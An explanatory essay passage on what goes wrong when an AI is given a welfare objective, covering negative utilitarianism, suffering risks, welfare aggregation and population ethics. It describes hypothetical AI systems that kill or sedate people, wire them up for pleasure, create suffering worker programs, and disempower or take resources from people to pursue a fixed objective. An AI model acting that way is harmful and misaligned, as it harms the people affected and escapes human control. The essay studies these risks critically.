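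These cases also don't show that a more powerful system would go to Bostrom's extremes. Today's chatbots mostly do what people ask, and nobody has given one both a fixed happiness objective and the power to pursue it without limit. The GPT-4o update did its damage in public, where users could complain, and OpenAI withdrew it within four days. The developers of a system that maximized reported happiness might get no such warning, because the people it had wired up would all report being very happy.

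## Would minimizing suffering be a safer instruction?

A system told to minimize suffering would have no reason to make contented people ecstatic. Its aim would also be less controversial, since people agree more readily about what is bad for them than about what is good. The instruction is based on negative utilitarianism, a family of views that give reducing suffering priority, or absolute priority, over increasing happiness.

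### The case for putting suffering first

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper denied that pain and pleasure are morally symmetrical. Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), quotes his main reason: suffering "makes a direct moral appeal" to other people, whereas someone whose life is already going well has no comparable claim on them to make him happier. Popper added that one person's pleasure can't outweigh another's pain. According to Magnus Vinding's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2022), Popper wanted governments to fight misery and leave the promotion of happiness mostly to private initiative.

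In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2020) asks whether you would accept a hundred dollars if it meant an hour of torture for somebody else. Few people would. He then asks whether you would give up a hundred dollars to prevent an hour of torture. This feels different, although the possible outcomes are almost the same. Vinding attributes the feeling to omission bias. This is a good argument for giving money away, but it gives less support to negative utilitarianism, because someone who counted happiness and suffering equally would also refuse the first offer and accept the second.

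Knutsson and Vinding (2024), in *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, give reasons specific to suffering. An emergency nearly always involves ending something terrible, and hardly anyone would use the word for a chance to make a comfortable person more comfortable. Severe suffering also has a victim, who may find it unbearable and may never have agreed to it. People starve if nobody relieves a famine, whereas no one misses out if nobody creates happy people on an empty planet.

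The claim that absent pleasure harms nobody is most convincing when applied to people who will never exist. Suppose a proxy declines a party invitation for its owner, who never learns that she would have met someone there who became her closest friend. She doesn't feel the absence, but most people would say that she had lost something.

Some defenders would disagree. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) reports that he can't detect anything above neutral in his own experience. Even after major accomplishments, he mainly felt relief. On this view, which resembles those of Epicurus and some Buddhist traditions, life gets better only by becoming less troubled. Knutsson thinks people who report positive experiences may partly be using a different label for the same kind of experience. They may also have experiences that he doesn't, and introspection seems unlikely to settle the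 matter.

### Four versions

The consequences depend heavily on how much priority suffering gets. Suppose 100 people will each experience 90 units of happiness and 10 of suffering over the rest of their lives. The table applies the four versions Ord distinguishes to a choice between these lives and an empty world.

| Version | Rule | When the empty world wins |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Only suffering counts | Always |
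| Lexical | Less suffering is always better, and happiness only breaks ties | Always |
| Lexical threshold | No amount of happiness can outweigh suffering beyond a certain point | If the lives contain suffering beyond that point |
| Weighted | Suffering counts k times as much as happiness | If k is above 9 |

A lexical rule works like alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. The weighted version, which Ord calls weak, gives each life this score:

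value = 90 − 10k

An empty world scores 0. If k is 1, as in classical utilitarianism, each life is worth 80 and the 100 lives together are worth 8,000. If k is 9, each life is worth 0, so the 100 lives tie with the empty world. If k is 12, each life is worth −30, so the empty world is better by 3,000.

The tipping point depends on how much happiness and suffering each life contains. If each contained 60 units of happiness and 40 of suffering, the empty world would score higher once k was above 1.5. A designer who doubled the weight on suffering as a modest precaution would then have a system that ranked the empty world above the populated one. The absolute version would rank the empty world higher even if each life contained a million units of happiness and one mild toothache.

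### A ruler with a painless weapon

In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), R. N. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy humanity instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering. A ruler who followed negative utilitarianism would therefore have a duty to use it, though almost anyone would call this wicked. Knutsson points out that the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had raised the same problem in 1955, as an objection to his own theory.

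Smart thought the theory also failed when applied to killing one person. It implies that a painless murder benefits the victim and that the mourners ought to be glad for him. Even a painful murder could be justified, since a man's future toothaches and illnesses will usually outweigh the brief pain of a dagger in his back.

Popper also held that people should tolerate the tolerant and resist tyranny, and a ruler who killed everyone would seem to violate both principles. Smart replied that tyranny is wrong because it leads to misery in the long run, which it could not do if the weapon killed everyone. According to Ord, Popper accepted that the conclusion would follow if minimizing suffering were the test of right action, but said he had meant it only as a rule of thumb for public policy. Vinding's critique disputes this reading, because Popper also called the fight against suffering a duty.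 An AI system instructed only to minimize suffering would have neither of Popper's other principles to restrain it.

### Does maximizing happiness have the same flaw?

Knutsson replies that classical utilitarians can't use this objection against negative utilitarianism, because their own theory also recommends killing everyone in some situations. Suppose a system could painlessly kill the 100 people and replace them with 100 new beings, each with 91 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. Total welfare, measured as happiness minus suffering, would rise from 8,000 to 8,100, so a system that maximized it would kill and replace them.

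A maximizer would also kill the original 100 people and replace them with beings who suffered far more, provided the new beings were happy enough. If each of 100 new beings had 200 units of happiness and 100 of suffering, total happiness minus suffering would rise to 10,000, while suffering rose tenfold, from 1,000 to 10,000. A minimizer would refuse to make this replacement.

The parallel holds in principle, because in both cases these people's wish to go on living matters under the theory only where it affects how much happiness or suffering there is. Knutsson considers the maximizer's killing worse than the minimizer's, because killing to prevent something bad is among the least objectionable kinds, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots an attacker. But the animal has little ahead of it except pain and the attacker threatens somebody else, and neither is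 true of 100 people who are happy nine tenths of the time.

The two systems might behave very differently in practice, because a minimizer would need only the weapon, while a maximizer would also need to be able to build the replacements. Until it could, each death would lower its total by 80 units, so it would have good reason to keep people alive.

Knutsson answers that a minimizer would also have many reasons not to kill all humans. Doing so would be extremely difficult and would leave wild animals suffering with nobody to help them. Even if every animal died, creatures that suffer might evolve again. An AI powerful enough to kill everyone might also go on to create far more beings that could suffer. These are good reasons for a minimizer instructed to consider all sentient life. But if its instructions mentioned only the citizens of one country, wild animals and anything that evolved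 later would not count.

In *Against negative utilitarianism* (2022), Gustafsson grants that many of the standard objections to the theory have counterparts for classical utilitarianism, and looks for new ones that don't. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* argues that the new objections have counterparts too, and that the versions facing classical utilitarianism are worse. This comparison matters to someone choosing between the two theories, but it is less reassuring to someone writing instructions for an AI, because showing that one theory is dangerous doesn't make the other safe.

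### Ord's other criticisms

Ord imagines a utopia full of love and excitement that is about to lose nearly all its joy, leaving its people with muzak and potatoes but no suffering. An absolute negative utilitarian wouldn't mind either way. A lexical negative utilitarian would bring about the loss if it saved one inhabitant from pricking her thumb on a rose, even if she thought the smell of the rose was worth it.

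Vinding replies that words such as "lose" make readers imagine disappointment, which the example rules out. He suggests starting with no world and choosing whether to create one full of bliss or one full of perfectly untroubled people. Choosing the untroubled world then seems much less strange. This is a fair way to compare two possible worlds, but a proxy's owner already has a life, and she may care about parts of it that she would not miss if someone took them away along with her memory of them.

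Ord's objection to thresholds starts with a long series of pains, from agony down to a pinprick, in which each is barely worse than the next. Suppose there are 1,000 steps and no pain is more than twice as bad as the one below it. Then agony is at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as bad as a pinprick. That number is enormous but finite, so if happiness can outweigh a pinprick, enough happiness should outweigh agony. To avoid this conclusion, a defender of thresholds seems to have to claim that one pain can be infinitely worse than another that feels nearly the same.

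Knutsson (2016) offers two replies to Ord. The boundary could be vague, like the boundary between bald and not bald. Or the value of happiness could have a ceiling. If all possible happiness could never be worth more than a million units, it could not outweigh suffering that counted for two million. Both replies are coherent, but a vague boundary is hard to write into software. A developer would have to choose a cut-off, and two patients with almost the same pain could then get completely different treatment.

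The weighted version has no cut-off, but Ord doubts that it makes sense to say suffering counts k times as much as happiness when the two have no common unit. If researchers recorded suffering in units half the size, every life would contain twice as many of them, and the researchers would have to halve k to reach the same verdicts. Knutsson points out that classical utilitarians also need a common unit, since they count the two equally. He suggests counting the smallest differences a person can notice. Until developers settle on a common unit, setting k to 1 doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because the way they scale the pain questionnaire could give suffering extra weight.

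The argument Ord considers his main one applies to every version. People regularly accept some discomfort for enjoyment, such as when they sprint for a bus to reach the theatre on time. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering for 10 of happiness. If k is 3, the trade scores 10 − 15 = −5, so the theory forbids it even though it would make everyone better off.

Knutsson replies that most such choices also prevent suffering. Exercise helps people avoid bad sleep and poor health, and someone who misses the play may be annoyed all evening. For a clearer case, he imagines a person who lets a medical company make her ill for a day and spends the fee on champagne instead of a decent sparkling wine. It seems reasonable to advise her against that. *Toby Ord's Main Argument Against Negative Utilitarianism Is Correct* answers that people enjoy hearing a favourite song on the radio even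 if they weren't bored before.

Knutsson also suggests that a unit of suffering may be worse for a person than a unit of happiness is good for her. In that case, the trade of 5 for 10 would not be in her interest, and the theory would be right to forbid it. This removes the contradiction, but it implies that someone who gladly made the trade, and would make it again, is wrong about her own life. A proxy that applied this view would be a trustee with a fixed opinion about how much pain is worth bearing, which nothing in her behaviour would support.

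### Rights, preferences and cooperation

Many people who give priority to suffering would forbid the ruler to use his weapon. Knutsson and Vinding note that some views combine a duty to reduce suffering with rights that protect life and autonomy. These views solve the problem only because they include those rights, so an AI would need the rights as a separate instruction that overrides the instruction to reduce suffering whenever the two conflict.

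Other defenders count frustrated preferences as bad in themselves. Suppose that thwarting a person's wish to live counts as 50 units of suffering, even if she dies without noticing. Killing the 100 people would then add 5,000 units and prevent only 1,000, so the system should leave them alone. But a child who is never conceived has no wish to live. Vinding accepts that on such views it would be better not to create the pain and the preferences. A system that followed this rule might therefore protect everyone alive and still try to stop them from having children.

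There is also a practical argument for restraint. Vinding thinks that reducing suffering almost certainly requires a firm commitment to non-violence, and Knutsson says that people with unusual values achieve more by compromising with others. This is good advice for humans, who need allies, but an AI that no longer needed anyone's help would have less reason to compromise. Knutsson mentions an argument that might still apply. A very large universe may contain many similar agents, and if the AI kills everyone, that is some evidence that the others will also do things it would hate. But this argument relies on a disputed theory of rational choice and on guesses about agents that nobody has observed.

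### What each instruction would advise one person

Nadia is 27 and gets up at five to train for a rowing championship. She has fallen in love with a man who may have to move abroad, and she hopes to have a child. Suppose her AI proxy estimates how each choice would change the rest of her life, including any loneliness or regret it would prevent.

| Choice | Added happiness | Added suffering | Proxy advises against it if k is above |
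|---|---|---|---|
| Hard training | 30 | 20 | 1.5 |
| The relationship | 90 | 25 | 3.6 |
| A child | 100 | 80 | 1.25 |

A happiness maximizer, with k at 1, would recommend all three. With k at 2, the proxy would recommend only the relationship. An absolute minimizer would advise against all of them, because each adds some suffering.

Defenders could fairly object to these figures, since Nadia might be so lonely without love that the relationship reduced her suffering overall. Even an absolute minimizer would then recommend it, but only as a remedy for loneliness. If a pill worked better, the minimizer would recommend the pill. If it controlled her medication and could keep her unconscious without risk, it would choose sedation over both, because she would never suffer again.

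The maximizer would make different mistakes. It would press Nadia to have a child she didn't want if it predicted more happiness than suffering. It would also accept 1,000 units of agony on her behalf for 1,001 units of pleasure. At the extreme, it might choose stimulating her brain with electrodes over letting her row. Both systems would count only how she felt, not whether she actually won a race or raised a child.

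A person who feels nothing scores zero under both instructions. Zero is a mediocre score for a maximizer, which would try to raise it by waking Nadia and making her happy, but it is a perfect score for a minimizer. Sedated people don't report pain, so a minimizer that relied on such reports would have the same feedback problem as a system that wired people up for pleasure.

A minimizer would still be useful for some tasks. If Nadia cracked a rib and put off seeing a doctor, it would keep reminding her, while a maximizer might book her a holiday instead because that would add more to her total. Knutsson and Vinding's point about consent suggests a better instruction: reduce the suffering that Nadia does not accept. A proxy following it would treat the rib, leave her training alone, and not sedate her if she objected. But it would have to respect her objection even when overruling her would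 reduce her pain, so it would no longer simply minimize suffering.

### Suffering on an astronomical scale

An AI that gave suffering no weight could be even more dangerous. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of severe suffering on a scale that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. Such suffering need not affect most people. Vinding imagines a future population of 10³² in which 99.999999% live extremely happy lives and the remaining one in a hundred million, or 10²⁴ people, suffer extremely.

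A superintelligent AI could cause suffering without being cruel. Sotala and Gloor point out that pain probably evolved because it guides behaviour efficiently. The AI might create huge numbers of worker programs and give them something like pain for the same reason. It might not give them anything like joy. According to one theory in psychology, joy encourages people to play and explore, which builds their skills and friendships. An AI that supplied its workers with everything they needed might have no use for that.

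An AI could create this kind of suffering if its designers failed to give it human values, or if they taught it to care only about humans. To study human psychology, it might also simulate people in enough detail that they are conscious, and then delete them.

Sotala and Gloor argue that even a system with a goal like classical utilitarianism could cause suffering on this scale. By one estimate, every second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. If redesigning the settlement robots so that they couldn't suffer took a day, the delay would lose about 8.6 × 10¹⁸ potential lives. A system that took the estimate literally might use the suffering robots. An absolute minimizer would not, but it would also have no reason to settle space with happy people.

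These arguments are about what could happen and depend on whether software can suffer, which nobody knows. If suffering requires a rare and complicated kind of mind, an indifferent AI would be less likely to create it by accident. Sotala and Gloor also report the more hopeful argument that people cause suffering mostly because it is convenient. Factory farming, for example, might end if growing meat from cells became cheaper. But efficiency reduces suffering only when the most efficient method is painless, and an indifferent AI would have no reason to choose a less efficient one to avoid causing pain.

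Sotala and Gloor do not conclude that an AI should minimize suffering regardless of the consequences. Some measures might make astronomical suffering less likely but human extinction more likely, or the reverse, and people with different values would disagree about such measures. They recommend looking for measures that reduce one risk without increasing the other, which nearly everyone could support. Research into which kinds of software can suffer might be one, because an AI's designers could then avoid creating such software by accident.

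## What goes wrong when welfare is added up across people?

Even if an AI's designers knew exactly which beings can suffer and how much, they would still have to combine that information into one ranking of outcomes. Suppose an AI runs a town's care service and knows everything about each person's welfare. It has one free evening of respite care, which both Leila and Tom want. The obvious rule is to add up everyone's welfare under each option and choose the one with the larger total.

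### A common scale

The care would raise Leila's welfare by 20 on her own scale and Tom's by 2 on his. If the two scales use the same unit, Leila should get it. But if one of Tom's units is worth 15 of Leila's, his gain equals 30 of hers and he should get it. We could know everything about each scale separately and still not know how many of Leila's units equal one of Tom's, just as we can't tell which of two shops is cheaper from price lists in pounds and yen without an exchange rate.

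The economist John Harsanyi thought that people compare one another's welfare all the time. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi 2008) gives the example of someone who can't use a ticket to a Mozart concert and wonders which friend would enjoy it most. That person is comparing how much each friend would gain, which is the kind of comparison that adding up welfare requires. John Rawls's theory of justice judges a society by how its worst-off members live, so it requires comparing people's levels of welfare instead.

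Harsanyi assumes that the same psychological laws apply to everybody:

welfare = V(the person's circumstances, the person's psychology)

Nobody knows the function V, and he expected people to make serious errors about people from very different cultures. But he argued that a judgment can be meaningful even if it is prone to error. An AI with perfect knowledge would know V if V exists, but more knowledge would not help if there is no such function.

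Karni and Weymark study relative utilitarianism, which scores each person's worst outcome as 0 and best as 1, then adds the scores. This gives a common scale without any knowledge of V. However, if Leila's life is at stake and Tom only stands to gain a window seat, both of their scores still run from 0 to 1, so his seat counts as much as her life. The rule gives people equal influence but doesn't count equal benefits equally.

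### Harsanyi's theorem

A common scale makes it possible to add welfare but gives no reason to do so. Harsanyi offered one in a 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states his theorem for a fixed population, with three assumptions:

1. What is good for each person follows expected utility theory. Every outcome has a number, called its utility, and a gamble is worth the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.
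2. What is good overall follows expected utility theory too.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that the overall ranking is a sum of people's utilities, each on a suitably chosen scale. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain why with an example about fruit, which works equally well for respite care. Suppose Leila and Tom each care only about their own evening off, and the service could toss either of two coins:

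- With the first coin, heads gives care to both of them and tails gives it to neither.
- With the second coin, heads gives care to Leila alone and tails gives it to Tom alone.

Each of them has a 50% chance of care with either coin, so the coins are equally good for both people and therefore equally good overall. If care for neither has a value of 0, then:

½ × value(both) = ½ × value(Leila alone) + ½ × value(Tom alone)

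Doubling both sides of the equation shows that the value of helping both people is the sum of the values of helping each. Giving everyone equal weight requires one more assumption, that it doesn't matter who has which level of welfare.

Someone who values equality for its own sake would object that the coins are not equally good, because only the first leaves Leila and Tom equal. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to Yudkowsky's plan for an AI that combines everyone's wishes, and answers that an AI with an extra concern for equality could make a choice that everybody opposes. Suppose the AI can give Leila and Tom a utility of 4 each, or toss a coin that gives one of them 10 and the other 0. Both would prefer the coin, which gives each of them 5 on average. But if the AI adds up their utilities and subtracts 0.3 for every point of difference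 between them, the coin scores 10 − 3 = 7 and the sure option scores 8, so the AI chooses the sure option. This reply is powerful before the toss, but afterwards one of them has nothing and wishes the AI had taken the sure option, and an egalitarian thinks this later complaint is the one that matters.

Fairness is a problem for the second assumption. If Leila and Tom need the evening equally, many people would rather toss a coin than give it straight to Leila. But if the two outcomes are equally good, a coin toss between them is worth the same as either, so expected utility theory can't rank the toss higher. Defenders of the theory can reply that getting care through favouritism is a different outcome from getting it through a fair draw. The AI would then have to know how bad favouritism is, as well as how much each person needs a rest.

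Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recount that Amartya Sen thought Harsanyi's theorem had little relevance to social ethics. His objection is that its utilities describe how to value gambles and need not be amounts of welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this with a case in which utility is the square root of welfare. If two people have 5 units of welfare each, their utilities add up to 4.47. If one has 10 and the other 0, the sum is 3.16, although total welfare is the same. A rule like this satisfies all of Harsanyi's assumptions, but it is prioritarian, meaning that it gives more weight to gains for people who are badly off.

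Greaves replies that before decision theory, "welfare" did not name an exact quantity that utility could differ from. People could tell that one life was better than another, but "twice as good" was as vague as calling one box twice the size of another without saying whether you mean height or volume. She concludes that Harsanyi was free to define the unit of welfare by how people should value gambles. That may settle what utilitarianism means, but an AI's designers would still have to decide how much risk a person should take with her own welfare, and under the theorem their answer would also determine the AI's policy on inequality.

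Real people also disagree about probabilities, and Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that the theorem fails when they do. Suppose Leila and Tom both want to bet their savings on a football match, each convinced that their own team will win. The bet looks good to both, but only because at least one of them is wrong. An AI could use its own probabilities instead, but it would then be respecting the wishes Leila and Tom would have if they shared its beliefs, which may differ from their actual wishes.

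### The utility monster

In the same book as his experience machine, Nozick described a "utility monster", a creature that gets far more welfare than people do from anything it consumes. If every pound produces 100 units of welfare for the monster and 1 unit for anyone else, a system that maximizes total welfare gives the monster all the money.

Diminishing returns do little to limit a utility monster's share. Suppose a town of 100 people shares its budget with a monster, and x pounds give a person √x units of welfare and the monster 100√x. Total welfare is highest when an extra pound would add the same amount whoever received it, which happens when the monster has 100² = 10,000 times as much money as each person. The monster therefore gets 10,000/10,100 of the budget, or about 99%.

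A prioritarian system would give the monster less because the monster is already well off. If the system adds up the square roots of everyone's welfare, the monster's share falls to about 18%. But the same rule would give the monster priority if it began in misery.

One commenter on the essay about Yudkowsky's plan suggests multiplying the monster's utility by a small number. Harsanyi's theorem permits unequal weights, but this multiplier would make a unit of welfare count for less because of who has it. Another possible reply is that our horror at feeding the monster may be a poor guide, because nobody can imagine being such a creature. This reply is less reassuring if someone could eventually build one.

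Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect that artificial intelligence could produce minds with much stronger claims to resources than any human has. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* uses the paper's term "super-beneficiaries" for beings that are much better than people at turning resources into well-being. If £20,000 supports one person for a year, and £2 runs a conscious program with a tenth of that person's welfare, then £20,000 would support 10,000 programs with 1,000 times as much welfare in total.

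In this example, no single program is a utility monster. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for blurring the difference between one mind that outweighs a human and many minds that do so together. The difference affects which remedies work. Relative utilitarianism would stop a single monster because it scales each individual's utility from 0 to 1. But every copy would also count on that full scale, so if there were 8 billion people and 80 billion copies, the people would have one eleventh of the influence.

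In their abstract, reproduced by Radio Bostrom, a podcast of Bostrom's papers, Shulman and Bostrom warn that ignoring digital minds could be a moral catastrophe if the minds have real interests, while a naive way of respecting those interests could be disastrous for humanity. They want reforms to moral norms and institutions, and plans for which kinds of minds to create. Planning ahead makes sense because a claim on resources is easiest to limit before the claimant exists. But a system that maximizes total welfare would count every mind left uncreated as a loss.

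*AI Sentience and Welfare Misalignment Risk* considers three responses to the possibility that machines could use resources better than people can. People could deny that machines matter, accept that they matter and let humanity be worse off, or accept that they matter but not try to maximize their welfare. The author leans towards the third but admits having no great argument for it. The essay's more practical suggestion is to build minds that take pleasure in human well-being, so that the two kinds of welfare compete less. But a maximizer could still save resources by making machines that take pleasure in simulated happy people instead of real ones.

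### More people or happier people

Digital minds would make population size a matter of choice, a case Harsanyi's theorem does not cover. Maximizing total welfare and maximizing average welfare always give the same answer when the population is fixed, but they can give opposite answers when its size can change.

Suppose an AI must choose between a million lives at a welfare of 100 each and a billion lives at 0.2 each. Welfare adds up to 100 million units in the first world and 200 million in the second, so on the total view, the second is better. This is an instance of what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any large population of very happy people, a much larger population of people with lives barely worth living would be better.

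Whether an AI would ever create such a world depends partly on the resources each life requires. Suppose it has a billion units of resources, a life at 100 requires 1,000 units, and a life at 0.2 requires one. It can support either of the two populations just described, so it chooses the billion lives at 0.2, which have the higher total welfare. But if keeping anyone alive requires at least 10 units, it can support only 100 million lives at 0.2. Their total welfare would be 20 million, compared with 100 million for the million happy lives, so it chooses the happy lives. Real people need a lot of resources to stay alive, which offers some protection, but conscious software might not need as much.

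The comparison also depends on where zero is. If designers set the zero point 0.3 units too low, the corrected figures are 99.7 and −0.1 per life, so the million lives total 99.7 million units and the billion total −100 million. When the population is fixed, an error of 0.3 doesn't affect the ranking because it changes every total by the same amount. Here the populations differ, and the error gives the world that ranked higher a negative total.

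*What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), a statement by 29 researchers, mostly philosophers and economists, says that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. Not all of them accept the conclusion, and the statement does not endorse the total view. Some distrust the intuition against the conclusion, because people are bad at imagining a billion lives and may picture a life "barely worth living" as a bad one. Others think the populations in the example could never exist, or that no clear line separates lives worth living from the rest. The paper also reports that Parfit himself, late in his career, called it a mistake to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions seem implausible.

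These are good reasons for a philosopher to keep the total view as a candidate, but weaker reasons for giving it to a powerful AI. Several of the arguments rely on the view being harmless in practice, which may not hold for an AI because it could have options that no government has had.

In *Against the Repugnant Conclusion*, John Q (2023) rejects adding up welfare across people. He regards utility as a theoretical device for comparing ways to share a community's resources, not a quantity in people's heads. If he is right, both the repugnant conclusion and an instruction to maximize total welfare lose their force, because there is nothing for the AI to add up.

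The average view avoids the original conclusion, since an average of 100 is higher than an average of 0.2. But suppose three people have welfare of 10, 8 and 3, for an average of 7. If the AI painlessly kills the least happy person, the average rises to 9. On the average view, this is an improvement, even though that person's life was worth living.

A defender of averaging can include everyone who ever lives. The victim then stays in the calculation, and if an early death cuts her lifetime welfare from 3 to 1, the average falls from 7 to 6.33. This makes killing her wrong, but averaging still gives bad answers about who should be born. If 100 people each have a welfare of 100, adding another 100 people at 90 lowers the average to 95, while adding one person in torment at −100 lowers it only to about 98. An AI that maximized the average and had to make one of these additions would create the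 tormented person instead of the 100 very happy ones.

Averaging over all lives can also lead back to the repugnant conclusion. Suppose a trillion people and animals have already lived, with an average welfare of 0. If the AI adds a million lives at 100, the average rises to about 0.0001. If it adds a billion at 0.2, the average rises to about 0.0002. The past population is so large that the new lives hardly change the number of lives being averaged, so the option that adds more total welfare gives the higher average. Zuber and colleagues mention cases like this, which Dean Spears and Mark Budolfson have studied. A forum discussion of their work, *Spears & Budolfson, 'Repugnant conclusions'*, reports their claim that no approach avoids every instance of the conclusion.

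### One person's agony

Adding can also give disturbing results when the population stays the same. Suppose an AI can spare 10 million people one unit of pain each, perhaps a mild headache, by letting one person suffer a million units of agony. The headaches add up to ten times as much as the agony, so a system would choose the agony whether it maximizes total happiness minus suffering or just minimizes total suffering. But nobody experiences all ten million units of pain, and if the AI spared the one person instead, the worst anyone would suffer is a headache.

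People often accept something similar when they don't know who will suffer. A city allows cars even though some residents will die in crashes and most of the others gain only shorter journeys. If the AI drew the victim by lot from the same 10 million people, each would face an expected pain of 1,000,000/10,000,000 = 0.1 units instead of a certain pain of 1. The lottery would be better for everyone before the draw, so Harsanyi's third assumption would support it.

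An AI with perfect knowledge couldn't use this argument, because it could identify the victim in advance. If the victim were Leila, she would face a million units of certain agony instead of one unit, and the choice would not be in her interest at any stage. The case for adding up small pains therefore weakens as the AI gets better at prediction.

The system could refuse to let any number of headaches outweigh agony. It might then have to forbid the cars, and it would have to stop adding at some point in Ord's long series of pains, each barely worse than the next.

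### Conditions that cannot all hold

Since each rule has an ugly result, a designer might hope to find a better one. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that some of the ugly results are unavoidable. Eckersley (2018), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, summarizes two of his theorems, and the simpler one has four conditions:

- **Quality.** Some population of equally and very happy people is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living.
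- **Dominance addition.** Making everyone better off and also adding people with lives worth living does not make a population worse.
- **Inequality aversion.** If a few people are very well off, and enough others are badly off, it is at least as good for everyone to share a level slightly above that of the badly off.
- **Egalitarian dominance.** If two populations are the same size, everyone in the first has the same welfare, and that level is higher than anyone's in the second, the first is better.

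Each condition seems reasonable, but no complete ranking of populations satisfies them all. The following example has four worlds. In it, the million people in world A are happy enough for the quality condition, and 999 million people count as "enough others".

| World | Who lives there |
|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 |
| B | The same million at 101, and 999 million at 0.05 |
| C | 1 billion people at 0.2 |
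| D | 1 billion people at 0.3 |

B is no worse than A, because everyone in A gains and the extra people have lives worth living. C is at least as good as B, because it nearly removes the inequality while making very few people slightly worse off. D is better than C, because everyone in D is happier. So D must be better than A, but the quality condition requires A to be at least as good as D.

The million people who fall from 101 to 0.2 lose a great deal, and someone might reject inequality aversion for their sake. That means rejecting it however many people at the bottom would gain. The total view keeps inequality aversion and gives up the quality condition. The average view rejects the first step, because average welfare falls from 100 in A to about 0.15 in B.

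Arrhenius's other theorem, from 2000, combines five other conditions with the requirement to avoid the repugnant conclusion, which the quality condition also rules out. No complete ranking can meet all six, so any such ranking must accept the repugnant conclusion or at least one of five alternatives. One alternative is to prefer torture for a few to adding many happy people, as the average view does. Another is to hold that no number of wonderful new lives can make up for a small loss to one person who is badly off.

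### Does a consistent AI need a single utility function?

Eckersley concludes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a single utility function, or any other objective that ranks every outcome. He thinks the problem already affects ordinary institutions, such as Britain's National Health Service, which compares treatments by the quality-adjusted years of life they add. Learning the objective from human feedback doesn't avoid the problem, because a learned ranking must also break one of the conditions. Giving total and average welfare fixed weights doesn't avoid it either, because the total can grow with the population until the average hardly counts.

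A designer could give up one condition and keep a complete ranking. The statement by Zuber and colleagues makes this easier to defend, because the total view satisfies the other three conditions in the example. Eckersley objects, partly on political grounds, that there is too little agreement among philosophers or the public to build any one choice into an AI responsibly. The theorems show that every utility function will conflict with something many people believe, but they do not show that such a function is impossible.

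He proposes two alternatives. In the first, the AI sometimes declines to rank two outcomes. It must leave at least two of the four comparisons unsettled, because if it accepts that B is at least as good as A, C as B, and D as C, it must also accept that D is at least as good as A. In the second, the AI assigns probabilities to different complete rankings. Every ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violating each condition must add up to at least 100%, and at least one of them must be 25% or more.

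The usual argument against letting an AI leave some outcomes unranked is that a rational agent must have a utility function. The essay on Yudkowsky's plan takes this for granted. But as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, expected utility theory rests on four axioms, including completeness, which requires that for any two prospects, at least one is at least as good as the other. An AI that declines to rank some outcomes violates this axiom, so the theorem that derives a utility function from the axioms doesn't apply to it.

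Someone might still exploit an AI that leaves some options unranked. Suppose the AI can't decide whether a hospital needs a nurse or a scanner more, but prefers a scanner with a warranty to one without. It starts with the scanner with the warranty, swaps it for a nurse, then swaps the nurse for the scanner without a warranty. It accepts each swap because it doesn't consider the new option worse than the one it gives up, yet it ends up losing the warranty for nothing. It could avoid this loss, without ranking nurses against scanners, by never accepting an option worse than one it has already given up.

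An observer could invent a utility function that fitted the AI's final choices, since some function fits any behaviour. But that would not mean the AI had used one. If it had started with a nurse, it might have ended up with different equipment, and the observer would then have invented a different function. So a consistent system need not have a single utility function in any sense that matters for Eckersley's argument.

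His second alternative is less secure. Suppose the AI gives a 25% probability to each of four rankings of the worlds, and each ranking breaks a different condition. Then there is a 75% probability that B is better than A, and the same probability that C is better than B, D than C, and A than D. If the AI always swaps a world for one that is probably better, it will keep cycling through all four. Eckersley suggests that it could act only when one option beats the others by a wide enough margin, and otherwise ask a human. It could also pick one ranking at random and keep to it, which would be consistent but would give it a single objective again. Averaging the rankings' scores would do the same, and would need a common scale for the theories as well as for the people.

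An AI also has to act even when it declines to rank the options. If it can't decide who should get a hospital's last bed, leaving the bed empty is a decision too, and probably the worst one. Eckersley lists other possibilities, such as choosing at random or searching for a clearly better option, and accepts that none is ideal. An AI running a care service can usually ask a human manager, but if a system makes thousands of decisions an hour, the manager might approve whatever it lists first.

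Eckersley also conjectures that uncertainty would make powerful AI systems less dangerous. He expects a system with a certain, open-ended objective to disempower almost everyone who might interfere with it, while an uncertain system would tolerate those people unless they threatened a wide range of goals. He compares the first system's certainty to the moral certainty of totalitarian governments. But he also suggests that an uncertain AI could do research to settle what is good, and this is an exception to his conjecture. A system that was unsure what was good, but sure that it needed more computers to find out, might still take them from people.

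## What happens when every citizen has an AI proxy?

A society wouldn't need a single objective for everybody if each citizen had a proxy and the proxies settled matters by debating, voting or bargaining. Each proxy would need information about only its own owner. But even if each proxy serves its owner well, the combined result can be bad for all the owners.

### Two trials with real people

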